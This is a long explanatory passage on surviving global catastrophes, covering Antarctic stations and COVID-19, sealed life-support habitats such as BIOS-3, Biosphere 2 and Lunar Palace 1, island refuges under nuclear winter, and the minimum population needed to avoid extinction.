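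Their best option would be to leave for McMurdo in the first summer. It is about 1,600 kilometres away by the tractor route, and its coast has seals and fish. Six men from Scott's last expedition survived the winter of 1912 in a snow cave on that coast, largely on seal and penguin meat. But Antarctica has almost no soil for growing food, and New Zealand is nearly 4,000 kilometres away across the Southern Ocean. Without a ship, a group of this size would probably live longer on the coast but eventually die there.

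### How well isolation worked against COVID-19

Antarctica stayed free of COVID-19 for most of 2020, while the virus spread on every other continent. Most winter crews happened to have sealed themselves in for the season before the virus was widespread. National programmes then cut the next summer's staff and required newcomers to quarantine and take tests. The virus came close to the continent in March 2020, when the cruise ship Greg Mortimer carried it from Argentina to Antarctic waters, and 128 of the 217 people on board tested positive.

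The first known COVID-19 outbreak at an Antarctic station infected 36 people at Chile's O'Higgins base in December 2020. A navy ship had delivered supplies there in the preceding weeks, and three of its crew tested positive after returning to Chile. A year later the virus infected about two-thirds of the 25 people at Belgium's Princess Elisabeth station, although all were vaccinated and had tested negative on the way. In November 2022 it infected about a tenth of the people at McMurdo, and the United States paused travel there for two weeks.

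Isolation worked well until people started arriving, and testing did not make arrivals entirely safe. Even a long closure may not eliminate every germ. After 17 weeks without outside contact, six of the twelve men wintering at a British base on Adelaide Island in 1969 came down with colds, one after another. Doctors never identified the cause.

A submarine crew could bring an infection aboard at the start of a patrol. Sinquin and colleagues note that SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, can spread through a tightly confined crew despite air treatment. A submarine that had already been under water for a month or two when a pandemic began would be among the safest places on Earth until its food ran low.

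Antarctic bases depend on contractors and supply ships, which can also bring in a virus. A station that turned them all away would be safe from infection but would run short of fuel within about a year. Submarine crews likewise depend on dockyards, reactor engineers and a food industry on shore.

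## Can a sealed habitat grow its own food and renew its own air?

A sealed habitat can renew its air and water for at least a year and grow most of its occupants' food. No crew has yet grown its whole diet inside one for that long, and every long trial has relied on electricity and some supplies from outside.

### How the loop works

People use oxygen to burn food and give off carbon dioxide and water. Green plants do the reverse, using the energy in light:

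CO₂ + H₂O + energy ⇌ CH₂O + O₂

Growing plants turn carbon dioxide and water into carbohydrate and oxygen (CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂), and people reverse this reaction when they use food for energy. Crops that feed one person therefore also absorb roughly as much carbon dioxide as that person breathes out, and replace the oxygen. Their roots also take up waste water, which evaporates from the leaves clean enough to collect and purify for drinking.

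Half or more of a crop is straw, roots and leaves that people can't eat. Unless the crew burns this waste or lets microbes rot it, later crops run short of the carbon and minerals it contains. Sewage has to go back to the plants for the same reason.

Researchers have run several long trials of the loop with people inside. *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation* describes a 2016 trial in which four people spent 180 days in a habitat in Shenzhen, China. The team ventilated a cabin if its oxygen fell below 19%. The table compares three other trials.

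| | BIOS-3 | Biosphere 2 | Lunar Palace 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run | Six months | Two years | 370 days |
| People inside | 2–3 | 8 | 4 |
| Light for crops | Lamps | Sun, through glass | Lamps |
| Cropping area per person | About 30 m² | 250 m² | 30 m² |
| Food grown inside | About half | About 80% | 73% by dry weight |
| Oxygen | Fully recycled | Staff added more after 16 months | Fully recycled |

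### BIOS-3: air, water and half the food

Soviet scientists built BIOS-3 in 1972 beneath an institute in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia. The welded stainless steel box measured 14 metres by 9 and held living quarters and three chambers for crops or algae. *Bios-3* (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997) describes three crewed runs of six, four and five months. The crews grew wheat, vegetables and chufa, a sedge with oily tubers, in nutrient solution instead of soil. They stayed healthy, and their weight changed by no more than a kilogram.

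The plants and algae renewed all the oxygen, and the crews recycled nearly all their water. Sources differ on how much of the food was grown inside. A later review, *Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems* (Gitelson and Lisovsky, 2008), reports that the habitat regenerated 93% of the food, but *Human Functions in a Biological Life Support System* (Gitelson and Okladnikov, 1997) applies that figure only to the plant part of the diet. Freeze-dried meat came in through an airlock every month. *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (Silverstone and Nelson, 1996) puts the share grown inside at about half.

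The BIOS-3 crews dried and stored their faeces, and burned the straw without returning the ash to the crops. They recycled only about 20% of the minerals, so each person needed about 600 grams of supplies a day, including 350 grams of plant nutrients and 208 grams of dry food. For 100 people over five years, that comes to 109 tonnes, almost as much as the 120 tonnes of grain that would feed them without a farm. The main benefit of BIOS-3 was that it recycled air and water. Without that recycling, the same 100 people would need about 330 tonnes of oxygen and absorbent chemicals, and about 900 tonnes of water.

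Small sources of contamination also matter more in a small loop. During the second run, nickel, chromium, aluminium and lead in the plants and their solutions rose ten- to twentyfold because metal leached from solder, new steel, a filter and a catalyst. The levels never became harmful, and the team fixed the problem by changing the materials. Over 20 or 30 years, a slower leak of the same kind could poison the crops or the people.

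### Biosphere 2: where the oxygen went

Biosphere 2 was much more ambitious. A private company spent about $150 million building a 1.27-hectare glass enclosure in the Arizona desert and filled it with a farm, a small rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a marsh and an ocean. Eight people entered on 26 September 1991 and stayed for two years.

The crew farmed 2,000 square metres and produced about 80% of their food. The rest came from seed stock and crops they had stored before closure, according to the Biosphere Foundation's *BIO2 Scientific and Engineering Accomplishments 1991-1993* (2014). They ate an average of 2,200 kilocalories a day and lost 10 to 20% of their weight, most of it in the first six months. Farming, processing food and cooking took about 45% of their time. The glass and its frame blocked more than half the sunlight, and both winters were unusually cloudy. Mites attacked the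 potatoes and beans, and cockroaches ate the ripening sorghum.

The oxygen problem developed more slowly. Dempster (2008), in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties*, records a fall from 20.9% to 14.4% in 475 days. Microbes in the roughly 30,000 tonnes of imported soil used oxygen to break down organic matter, giving off carbon dioxide. Plants should have turned this gas back into oxygen, but the exposed concrete absorbed much of it and formed calcium carbonate, which trapped the oxygen. The loss came to about 12 tonnes, roughly four times what eight people would breathe in that period.

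Mark Nelson, one of the crew, compared breathing the air at 14% oxygen to being at the top of a 15,000-foot mountain. Staff outside began pumping in oxygen in January 1993, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. People in a refuge cut off from the surface would have no such help. They could make oxygen by splitting water, as submarine crews do, if they noticed the fall in time and had enough power. Dempster calculates that a leak of 1% of the air per day would have hidden the oxygen decline. Leaks would help replenish a refuge's oxygen, but they would be dangerous if the outside air was contaminated.

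This result matters to anyone planning a farm in a concrete bunker. Bare concrete and rich soil, both of which the BIOS-3 team avoided, are a poor combination in a sealed space.

### Lunar Palace 1: a year with four people

China's Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, has come closest to a workable refuge farm. It has a volume of 500 cubic metres, with 120 square metres of crops on three tiers. *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a 370-day run with two groups of four volunteers. The first group spent 60 days inside, the second 200, and then the first returned for another 110.

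The volunteers grew 35 kinds of plants and raised mealworms for protein, feeding the worms partly on straw and old leaves. The volunteers recovered almost all the nitrogen and water from their urine, and microbes broke down 67% of the solid waste. Carbon dioxide averaged about 0.12% and never went much above 0.4%, while in BIOS-3 it had at times passed 2%.

The team also cut the power for two, three and four hours. With the lamps off, carbon dioxide rose by about 0.03 percentage points an hour, then returned to normal within a day after the power came back. At that rate, it would reach 2% of the air in less than three days. A refuge with a farm therefore needs backup power or a stored carbon dioxide absorbent. It also has much less time to fix its generator than a crew living on grain with an open air intake.

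Fu and colleagues report that Lunar Palace 1 recycled 98.2%, by weight, of what its crew needed to live. Water dominates this measure. In BIOS-3, water made up nearly 11 of the 13 kilograms that one person needed each day, so a habitat could recycle all its water and oxygen, import all its food, and still reach 93%. Lunar Palace 1 brought in 27% of its food by dry weight. If each crew member ate the equivalent of 240 kilograms of grain a year, which is what one adult needs, about 65 kilograms of that came from outside.

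The balance also depends on who is inside. In an earlier 105-day run, 69 square metres of plants kept up with the carbon dioxide from one man and two women but not from three men, according to the *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*. A refuge whose residents have children or take in survivors would need spare growing space from the start.

More recent work has not gone further. Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues (2025), in *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics*, found no official programme outside China pursuing a complete closed loop. NASA demolished its planned test complex after 2004. In October 2025 Matthias Beach spent two weeks alone in SAM, a small sealed habitat at Biosphere 2, and grew 144 pea plants during the first week. This was the habitat's longest stay so far, according to SAM (2025), but the peas offset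 only part of the carbon dioxide he produced.

### What it costs in energy to grow food under lamps

An adult who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in about 10 megajoules, which is a steady 116 watts. Growing that food takes far more. A good LED lamp turns roughly 60% of its electricity into light that plants can use. A healthy crop stores perhaps 6% of that light as plant matter, and people can eat about 45% of the plant. Multiplying these gives

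0.60 × 0.06 × 0.45 ≈ 0.016

so about 1.6% of the electricity ends up as food, and one person's diet takes 116 / 0.016, or about 7 kilowatts. With a range of 1 to 2%, the answer is 6 to 12 kilowatts per person, around the clock.

BIOS-3 did much worse. Its lamps and other equipment drew about 400 kilowatts for two or three people. Most of the inefficiency came from the lamps, but the crops were also only moderately productive. The wheat yielded about 12.5 grams of grain per square metre a day under light nearly half as strong as full sunshine, so about 1% of the light energy ended up in the grain. With modern LEDs, the same crop would need about 18 kilowatts per person. The lower figures assume the crew can match the yields of good laboratory growers year after year.

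Sunlight would remove the need for lamps, but it would make the refuge dependent on the surface and would fail when soot or ash darkened the sky. Biosphere 2 had sunlight and still used an average of 700 kilowatts of electricity, or almost 90 kilowatts per person, according to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*.

Growing food indoors for 100 people, at 6 to 12 kilowatts each, would take roughly a megawatt, about 50 times the 20 kilowatts that would run a simple bunker. A diesel generator would burn 45 to 90 litres a day to grow one person's food, while two-thirds of a kilogram of stored grain would feed that person for the day. An indoor farm therefore makes sense only with a power source that lasts for decades, such as a nuclear reactor, a geothermal well or a protected hydroelectric plant. Nearly all the energy an indoor farm uses turns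 into heat that the refuge must get rid of. BIOS-3 got its power from a hydroelectric plant on the Yenisei and used the river for cooling.

### Food from bacteria and chemistry

Baum and colleagues recommend making food chemically, which they say takes less energy than photosynthesis, though the food may taste worse. Denkenberger, a co-author, later founded ALLFED, which studies ways to feed people if the sun is blocked or industry fails.

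Bacteria that live on hydrogen could supply a person's calories with roughly a tenth of the electricity that crops need. Splitting water, as submarines do for oxygen, also yields hydrogen, and the bacteria grow on this hydrogen, some of the oxygen, carbon dioxide and ammonia. A kilogram of dry cells requires about 0.44 kilograms of hydrogen, which takes about 23 kilowatt-hours to make. That kilogram contains nearly 5 kilowatt-hours of food energy, so about a fifth of the electricity becomes food. Allowing for pumps, ammonia and drying, a cautious figure is 15%, and one person's calories would then take about 0.8 kilowatts. The process also renews the air, because it leaves over about one molecule of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide the bacteria absorb.

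People couldn't live on these cells alone. They are mostly protein and, like the algae that the Krasnoyarsk team first tried, contain a lot of nucleic acid, which the body turns into uric acid. Too much uric acid can cause gout and kidney stones. Gitelson and Lisovsky estimated that algae could supply only 5 to 10% of a normal diet.

Bacteria would be most useful as a replacement for meat. Gitelson and Lisovsky estimate that producing 50 grams of animal protein a day would require doubling the plants in the habitat, whereas microbes could produce the same amount with a few kilograms of equipment per person and some electricity. Fats could be made chemically. German factories made edible fat from coal during the Second World War, and a chemical plant could in principle make it from carbon dioxide and hydrogen. Carbohydrates are harder to synthesise, so a refuge would probably still grow wheat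 and potatoes, but on a smaller area and with less power.

For synthesizing fat, equipment would be a greater obstacle than energy. A crop needs lamps, water, nutrients and someone to look after it, while a chemical plant that makes fat needs high pressure, metal catalysts and tight temperature control. The crew could save seed from each harvest, but they would have to store or manufacture any replacement reactor vessel.

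### Why the machines wear out first

A habitat that recycles its air, water and food still depends on machines to move, light and measure them. Gitelson and Lisovsky report that in decades of closed experiments, every breakdown was technical and none had a biological cause. Living things can repair themselves. One algal culture recovered in a day after the team damaged it so badly that its initial growth fell by 70%. Pumps and other machines can't repair themselves, so how long the habitat lasts depends on them.

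Biosphere 2 shows the risk of taking this too far. Microbes, mites and root worms caused much of its trouble, and soil gives pests far more places to hide than a steel chamber with nutrient solution. The Krasnoyarsk runs also lasted no more than six months, too short for slow diseases or salt build-up to appear.

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* models a settlement's endurance using its stocks of the items it can't fully replace. The time left for each item is its usable stock divided by the yearly shortfall. The settlement's independence ends when the first indispensable item runs out, so a surplus of wheat can't make up for the failure of the last oxygen sensor.

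The same study estimates that a settlement of 1,000 people growing at 1% a year would need about 1.8 tonnes of replacement and additional equipment per resident per year. At that rate, 100 people would need about 11,000 tonnes over 60 years, more than seven times the 1,440 tonnes of grain they would eat. A refuge on Earth would need less, because it has no use for spacesuits or a pressurised hull and might not grow, but even a tenth of that amount would weigh three-quarters as much as the grain. Making the equipment on site would raise the settlement's average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts, and the settlement would still need some imports.

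Replacing lamps is manageable. LEDs usually last about 50,000 hours before they dim noticeably, which is under six years of continuous light. A farm planned for 60 years would need about ten sets, which the crew could store, though the lamps' power supplies age on the shelf. Pumps and fans wear out in a few years of constant use, but the crew can rebuild them with simple tools if it has bearings and seals. Oxygen sensors often last only two or three years, and no small group can make computer chips. Most medicines lose strength over years or decades. Dempster writes that a closed system would have to produce medicines and building materials, among other things, and that Biosphere 2 left these problems unsolved.

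With a reactor, a large stock of spare parts and a crew that could take apart and rebuild its machinery, a sealed refuge might keep its farm going for one or two decades. This is a guess, because the longest trial lasted two years and the people inside could telephone for help.

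## Which islands could support people if the rest of the world failed?

Australia and New Zealand are the strongest candidates. Both grow far more food than their people eat, and both would probably still grow enough in a severe nuclear winter. But their farms run on imported diesel, and neither country usually holds much more than a month's supply. A small island with a few hundred people might get by without imports and escape attackers' notice, but one infected ship or a few bad years could wipe out the community.

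### Keeping a disease out

*The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) was the first ranking of island nations as refuges, and appeared shortly before Covid-19 became a pandemic. Matt Boyd runs a research company in New Zealand, and Nick Wilson is a professor of public health at the University of Otago. They compared 20 sovereign island states, each with more than 250,000 people and no land border, in nine areas covering location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland. The rest were well behind, including rich countries such as Japan and Malta.

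The scores left out how quickly a government could close its borders, a gap Boyd and Wilson acknowledged. Samoa shows how much that can matter. In 1918 New Zealand governed the western islands and the United States governed the eastern ones, less than 100 kilometres away. On 7 November the steamer Talune reached Western Samoa from Auckland carrying influenza, and the New Zealand administrator let the passengers land. Within about two months roughly 8,500 people had died, more than a fifth of the population. The American governor, a naval officer named John Poyer, quarantined arriving ships, and villagers patrolled the shore to turn back boats from the west. He kept the restrictions in place for more than a year, and they prevented any deaths in American Samoa.

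During the Covid-19 pandemic, islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people and other places had 194, according to a comparison cited by Jehn and colleagues. The islands generally had weaker health systems. Places that tried to keep the virus out altogether, many of them islands, had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere. These are correlations, and other research suggests that good government explains part of the difference. More democratic islands, for example, had tighter border controls and fewer deaths.

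China and Western Australia kept the virus out for most of two years, though neither is an island. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute attributes this to centralised government, an ability to isolate themselves and a strong wish to do so. The two otherwise had little in common. China is authoritarian and has long, busy land borders, while Western Australia is a democratic state separated from the rest of Australia by desert.

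Baum and Adams wrote their study before either refuge reopened. Western Australia reopened in March 2022, after vaccinating nearly all its adults. China kept its controls until December 2022, and the virus then infected most of its people within about two months. Estimates of the deaths run from under 100,000 to nearly two million. Isolation had delayed infection, but the benefit of that delay depended on vaccines that other countries had helped develop. Both places also kept trading, with Western Australia shipping iron ore throughout. Their success is good evidence that a government can keep people out for two years, but little evidence about whether it could manage without imported goods.

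### Growing enough food in a nuclear winter

A nuclear winter would darken the sky and end much of that trade. In a second study, Boyd and Wilson asked which island nations could still feed themselves. They estimated the food energy each country produces per person and reduced it by the losses that another team's climate and crop models predicted for three sizes of war. In these wars, burning cities would put 5, 27 or 150 teragrams (million tonnes) of soot into the upper atmosphere, where it can stay for years. Five is a common estimate for a war between India and Pakistan, and 150 for an all-out war between NATO and Russia. Boyd and Wilson counted an island as able to feed itself if it still produced 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight.

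Five of the 38 island nations passed in the worst case. The table gives the preprint's figures for kilocalories produced per person per day. Peer review later changed some of the figures but not the main conclusions.

| Country | Normal year | 5 Tg | 27 Tg | 150 Tg | Extra people it could feed at 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 12,989 | 11,463 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 9,349 | 7,837 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
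| Iceland | 11,660 | 10,145 | 6,868 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,313 | 3,153 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 3,324 | 2,935 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 2,272 | 2,322 | 1,948 | Short by 145,000 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 4,586 | 4,227 | 1,854 | Short by 44 million |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 2,496 | 2,241 | 979 | Short by 61 million |

In the same models, food production falls by 97% or more in China, France, Russia and the United States. The sea limits cooling on islands by releasing stored heat, and most of the cooling would occur in the northern hemisphere, where the nuclear powers are.

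The other 30 island nations fail even at 5 teragrams, an amount that barely changes production in most of the countries listed. Most of the 30 probably can't feed themselves in a normal year, so they would go hungry if shipping stopped, whatever the weather.

The 150-teragram case is at the high end of published estimates. One analysis estimates about 30 teragrams for a war between the United States and Russia, with a range of 14 to 66, and some researchers doubt that the fires would lift so much soot. The figures are too optimistic in another respect, because they account for lost warmth, light and rain but assume that farmers still have fuel and everyone gets a fair share of the food.

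Boyd and Wilson then compared the eight countries on 13 factors that might hold a society together, including energy, manufacturing, political stability, education and defence. Australia had the best average rank, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. The comparison is more useful as a list of things that could go wrong than as a ranking. The average gives the share of people online as much weight as the supply of energy, and it puts Indonesia fourth although 44 million Indonesians would have nothing to eat in the worst case.

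Iceland is the most doubtful candidate. Jehn and colleagues point out that it lies far enough north to suffer a large drop in temperature. It also depends heavily on fishing, and they expect catches to fall in most seas.

Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands lose the least food of the five, 4% and 13% in the worst case. Boyd and Wilson rate them lower because they lack the industry to keep a modern society going. But most families there grow their own root crops with hand tools, so they would lose less if trade ended. If the aim is to keep some people alive rather than to preserve industry, these two countries may be as good a refuge as New Zealand.

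### Diesel and spare parts

New Zealand has plenty of food but could still be in trouble if the rest of the world failed, because it imports all its refined fuel, mostly from South Korea, Singapore and Japan. It burns about 3.7 billion litres of diesel a year, and its only oil refinery closed in 2022. Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues calculated in *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* how little diesel it would take to feed all 5.1 million New Zealanders if farmers grew only one food.

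| Food | Land needed, normal climate | Diesel a year, normal climate | Diesel a year, severe nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 117,000 hectares | 5.4 million litres | 13.3 million litres |
| Potatoes | 84,000 hectares | 12.3 million litres | 27.8 million litres |
| Milk | 642,000 hectares | 38.7 million litres | 93.8 million litres |

These figures cover farm machinery and short truck journeys to a mill or factory. Potatoes need the least land, but a hectare of potatoes takes almost three times as much diesel as a hectare of wheat, and the harvest weighs more than six times as much. Winter figures are higher because farmers would have to cultivate about 2.6 times as much land to get the same amount of food.

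Producing enough wheat for the whole country would therefore take well under 1% of the diesel New Zealand now uses. The government's planned minimum reserve of 21 days' supply, or 213 million litres, would last 16 years if used only for winter wheat. But the diesel would spoil long before then, and hospitals, food lorries and water companies would also need some. Even if the country cut its total use by 90%, the reserve would run out in about seven months.

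New Zealand farmers could grow their own fuel, because canola oil can be made into a diesel substitute. In a normal climate, 4,600 hectares of canola could supply the wheat farms, but a severe nuclear winter with longer truck journeys would require 35,000 hectares. The country now grows roughly 700. A plant at Rolleston already presses about 14 million litres of canola oil a year for cooking, close to the amount needed, but New Zealand would have to build the equipment to turn the oil into fuel before shipping stopped.

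Growing food near the people who eat it also saves fuel. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, measured lawns, parks and sports fields in Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of about 92,000 people. That land could feed a fifth of the residents if planted with the best crops. Another 1,140 hectares just outside the city could feed the rest, with 110 hectares of canola to fuel the tractors.

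Wilson says in a University of Otago statement that New Zealand also can't make many of the replacement parts its farms use, and that it has become more dependent on imported diesel and digital systems since the 1980s, when researchers first studied what a nuclear war would do to the country. Boyd and Wilson think the end of trade could gradually push New Zealand back to something like eighteenth-century farming. But the philosopher Toby Ord found it hard to see why the country wouldn't keep most of its technology, and Turchin and Green expected it to stay at least at a mid-twentieth-century level. Boyd and Wilson have the better case, because New Zealand in 1950 also imported its oil and steel and most of its machinery.

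Eighteenth-century farming in New Zealand would be enough to keep the species alive. Feeding the country's present population takes about 1.16 million tonnes of wheat a year, which would need 1.16 million hectares at a pre-industrial yield of one tonne per hectare. New Zealand already uses 1.73 million hectares for dairy farming, so it has enough land, at least in a normal climate. But it may not have enough ploughs, draught animals and people who know how to use them, and many could starve while the rest learned.

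New Zealand had a partial test in 2026, when the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil travels, closed soon after American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February. Within days petrol reached three New Zealand dollars a litre and some filling stations ran dry. Boyd and Wilson (2026), in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, argue that the government had known about the danger for years but had no agreed system of rationing. Its fuel plan listed critical users but not how much each one needed, and seems to have left out farm machinery. Boyd and Wilson estimate that the country's fuel stocks could last about 160 days if only essential services were supplied. A government briefing in February had given more attention to basic needs such as food and water, but Boyd and Wilson (2026), in *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing*, still found gaps in it.

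Tankers kept arriving from elsewhere, so the crisis was much milder than a complete halt to trade would be. The government has since extended its contract for a diesel reserve at the site of the old refinery. According to Xinhua's *New Zealand extends strategic diesel reserve to August 2027* (2026), the tanks hold enough diesel for about nine days of normal use.

Australia also depends on imported fuel. It produces more than three times the energy it uses, but much of that is coal and gas, which tractors can't burn. Xinhua's *Australia's diesel stocks rise to 34 days amid global supply disruptions* (2026) reports that 43 fuel ships were on their way there at the end of October. Australia has more industry than New Zealand and could convert more of its coal, gas and crops into fuel, but probably not before its diesel ran out. Its alliance with the United States could also make it a target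 in a nuclear war.

### Small remote islands

Turchin and Green looked for islands that a small group could use as a refuge. They think only a few of the world's perhaps one million islands would be suitable. An ideal island would be several thousand kilometres from any large settlement, away from shipping routes and without an airstrip. It would already have 100 to 1,000 residents, as well as fertile soil, fresh water, wood and a local source of energy. It would also have a harbour for large ships and an ice-free mountain at least a kilometre high where people could escape a tsunami. The island would need to be geologically stable, easy to defend, safe from rising seas and legally open to building, which rules out many nature reserves and military bases.

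Some of these qualities work against each other. A good harbour lets in supply ships, but also looters and infected refugees. Turchin and Green count an airstrip as a weakness because it would let people arrive quickly in an emergency.

They prefer Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion. A return voyage takes 28 days. The main island covers about 7,000 square kilometres and has deep fjords, fresh water, mountains and probably some volcanic heat. Strong winds circle Antarctica at that latitude and might delay fallout from the north.

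Kerguelen's isolation suits a refuge much better than its food supply does. About 45 people live there, at a research station supplied by ship. Turchin and Green count its 3,000 sheep as an advantage. If the islanders could slaughter 800 a year without shrinking the flock, and each sheep gave 18 kilograms of meat at 2,500 kilocalories per kilogram, the meat would feed about 40 people. Fish, seabirds and wild plants would add to that, but a settlement of several hundred would need to grow crops on cold, windy tundra where nobody farms. The islands also have no large trees, so survivors could not build ships and might never leave. Turchin and Green suggest bringing tree seeds and windbreaks.

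Islands face many hazards. A hurricane in 1780 killed about 22,000 people in the Caribbean, and an eruption on Martinique in 1902 killed about 30,000. Old volcanic islands can collapse into the sea, and polar ones could freeze over if the climate cooled by a few degrees. Migrating birds can also carry disease past any quarantine. This happened at Kerguelen in late 2024, when H5N1 bird flu arrived and killed large numbers of elephant seals.

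Being cut off can be dangerous even without a disaster. Around a thousand years ago, Polynesians settled Mangareva, Pitcairn and Henderson in the south-east Pacific. Pitcairn had good stone for tools but poor fishing. Henderson, a raised coral island, had turtles, birds and shellfish but no hard stone and very little fresh water. Mangareva, several hundred kilometres away, had by far the most people and a lagoon full of pearl shell for fish hooks. For centuries, canoes carried goods between the islands, and probably marriage partners too.

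Archaeologists found that imported stone and pearl shell stopped reaching Henderson by about 1500. Mangareva's people had cut down most of their large trees, so they may have run out of timber for long-distance canoes. Henderson's people made do with clam shell and bone, but within a century or so the island was empty. When the mutineers from HMS Bounty reached Pitcairn in 1790, they found carvings and stone tools but no people. Nobody knows whether the last islanders died there or sailed away. Henderson and Pitcairn had lost only one trading partner, Mangareva, but neither could replace what it supplied. About 50 people live on Pitcairn today, and they rely on a supply ship.

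Even a remote island that can feed its people can be conquered once outsiders have a ship and a reason to come. Turchin and Green call the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, a "proven refuge" because people have lived there for more than a thousand years, but most archaeologists now date the first settlement to around 1500. The Moriori lived there alone for about three centuries, hunting seals and gathering shellfish, and gave up warfare. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived from New Zealand with guns, killed some 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. By the 1860s only about a hundred of perhaps 1,700 Moriori were left.

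### An island or a bunker?

An island's greatest advantage over a bunker is that its food renews itself. By Boyd and colleagues' figures, 100 people could live on 2.3 hectares of New Zealand wheat, or about six hectares in a severe nuclear winter. Without fertiliser or machines they might need 23 hectares, which is still only a small farm and doesn't need the megawatt of power that an indoor farm would. Islanders also need no equipment to supply air or remove waste heat, so their survival depends on far fewer machines.

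The five island nations that pass Boyd and Wilson's test also have more than 30 million inhabitants between them, while a typical refuge is designed for about 100. These people, including doctors, mechanics and farmers, would already be in place when disaster struck. If the islands lost nine people in ten, about three million would remain.

The drawback of islands is that they share their air and sea with the rest of the world. Soot from a war in the Northern Hemisphere would reach them, though later and in smaller amounts. After the Tambora eruption in Indonesia in 1815, fish catches fell in many regions. An asteroid is more likely to hit ocean than land, and the waves could strike low-lying coasts far away. Turchin and Green conclude that islands suit long but fairly mild catastrophes, while bunkers and submarines suit short, violent ones.

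They therefore recommend putting a bunker on an island. The businessman Richard Branson did this on a small scale in 2017, when he sheltered from Hurricane Irma in the concrete wine cellar of his house in the Caribbean. In a nuclear winter, islanders could live on a bunker's five-year stock of grain and then return to farming, provided their fields recovered before the grain ran out.

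## How many survivors would it take to avoid extinction?

A few hundred people living close together would probably be enough, if they could leave their refuge within a generation or two and raise large families. About 100 might be enough with luck. A group that had to stay isolated for many centuries without growing would need several thousand people to be reasonably safe. Published estimates range from under 100 to 44,000, mainly because researchers assume different lengths of isolation and amounts of bad luck.

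### Two ways of counting people

The biologist Mark Shaffer introduced the idea of a minimum viable population in 1981, defining it as the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years despite chance events and natural catastrophes. *Minimum viable populations* (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011) notes that Shaffer chose both numbers "tentatively and arbitrarily", and that later researchers more often use a 95% chance over 50 to 100 years. *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* (Traill, Brook and colleagues, 2010) reports that the median estimate of minimum viable population for 1,198 species shifted by up to 10,000 individuals depending on whether the target was a 50% or a 90% chance of survival.

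Headcount can also be misleading, because some people pass on far more genes than others. Geneticists therefore use the effective population size (Ne), the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, everyone has the same chance of becoming a parent. Real groups include children, people past childbearing and people who never have children, so in humans Ne is usually about a third of the headcount.

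An unequal number of men and women lowers it further:

Ne = (4 × Nm × Nf) / (Nm + Nf)

where Nm is the number of men who breed and Nf the number of women. A submarine crew of 120 men and 10 women would count as 4,800 / 130, or about 37 people. The scarcer sex dominates because every child gets half its genes from each parent, so ten women supply half the genes of the whole next generation. In an example from *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?*, 99 females and one male count as only about four.

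Hanson suggested that a sperm bank could compensate for a refuge's small population. It would hardly help the submarine crew in the first generation, since even a thousand donors would raise their Ne only from 37 to about 40. It would help more if their daughters and granddaughters kept using new donors, which would have an effect similar to a few immigrants joining in each generation. The survivors would have to keep the samples frozen throughout, and the bank would not solve the shortage of mothers. If each of the ten women raised six children, the next generation would still be less than half the size of the crew.

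### Chance runs of deaths

Large populations average out good and bad luck, but small ones may not. If births and deaths strike people independently, the chance that a group eventually dies out is

(d / b)^N

where b is the yearly birth rate, d is the death rate and N is the number of people at the start. Suppose 100 people have a birth rate of 3% and a death rate of 2.5%. The chance of dying out is about one in 80 million. If the birth rate is only 2.52%, it is about 45%. Whether the group grows therefore matters far more than whether it begins with 100 people or 150.

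The formula is too optimistic because it ignores the need for partners of the right age and sex. If only five babies are born in a period, the chance that they are all the same sex is one in sixteen. The formula also leaves out harvest failures, epidemics and fires, which can strike everybody in the same week, so extra people give much less protection against them.

Cameron Smith, an anthropologist at Portland State University, and his colleague William Gardner-O'Kearny simulated this kind of bad luck. They started several separate populations of 1,000 people each and let them grow towards a ceiling of just under 6,000 over 210 years. One collapsed after a random catastrophe killed so many people of breeding age that the rest had trouble finding partners. Fewer births then made partners even harder to find in the next generation. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020), a study of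 spacecraft that would carry whole communities to other stars, calls this an extinction vortex.

Wild animals show a similar pattern. In records of isolated bighorn sheep herds over 50 years, cited by Traill and colleagues, herds of fewer than 50 died out and those of 100 or more generally survived. No size brings the risk to zero. Escudero, Buceta and colleagues proved this in *Extinction in population dynamics* for a simple model of bacteria-like organisms that always die outside their refuge. Earlier equations, which treated the population as a smooth quantity, had implied that a large enough refuge guarantees survival.

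### Inbreeding

Everyone carries a few harmful gene variants that do little damage unless a child inherits the same one from both parents. In a small closed group, the parents are increasingly likely to be related and to carry the same variants. Geneticists track this through diversity, measured as the chance that the two copies of a gene in one person differ. The share of the original diversity left after t generations is

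(1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

A group with an effective population size (Ne) of 50 loses about 1% of its heterozygosity, a measure of genetic diversity, each generation. Over ten generations it loses about 10%, compared with about 1% for a group with an Ne of 500.

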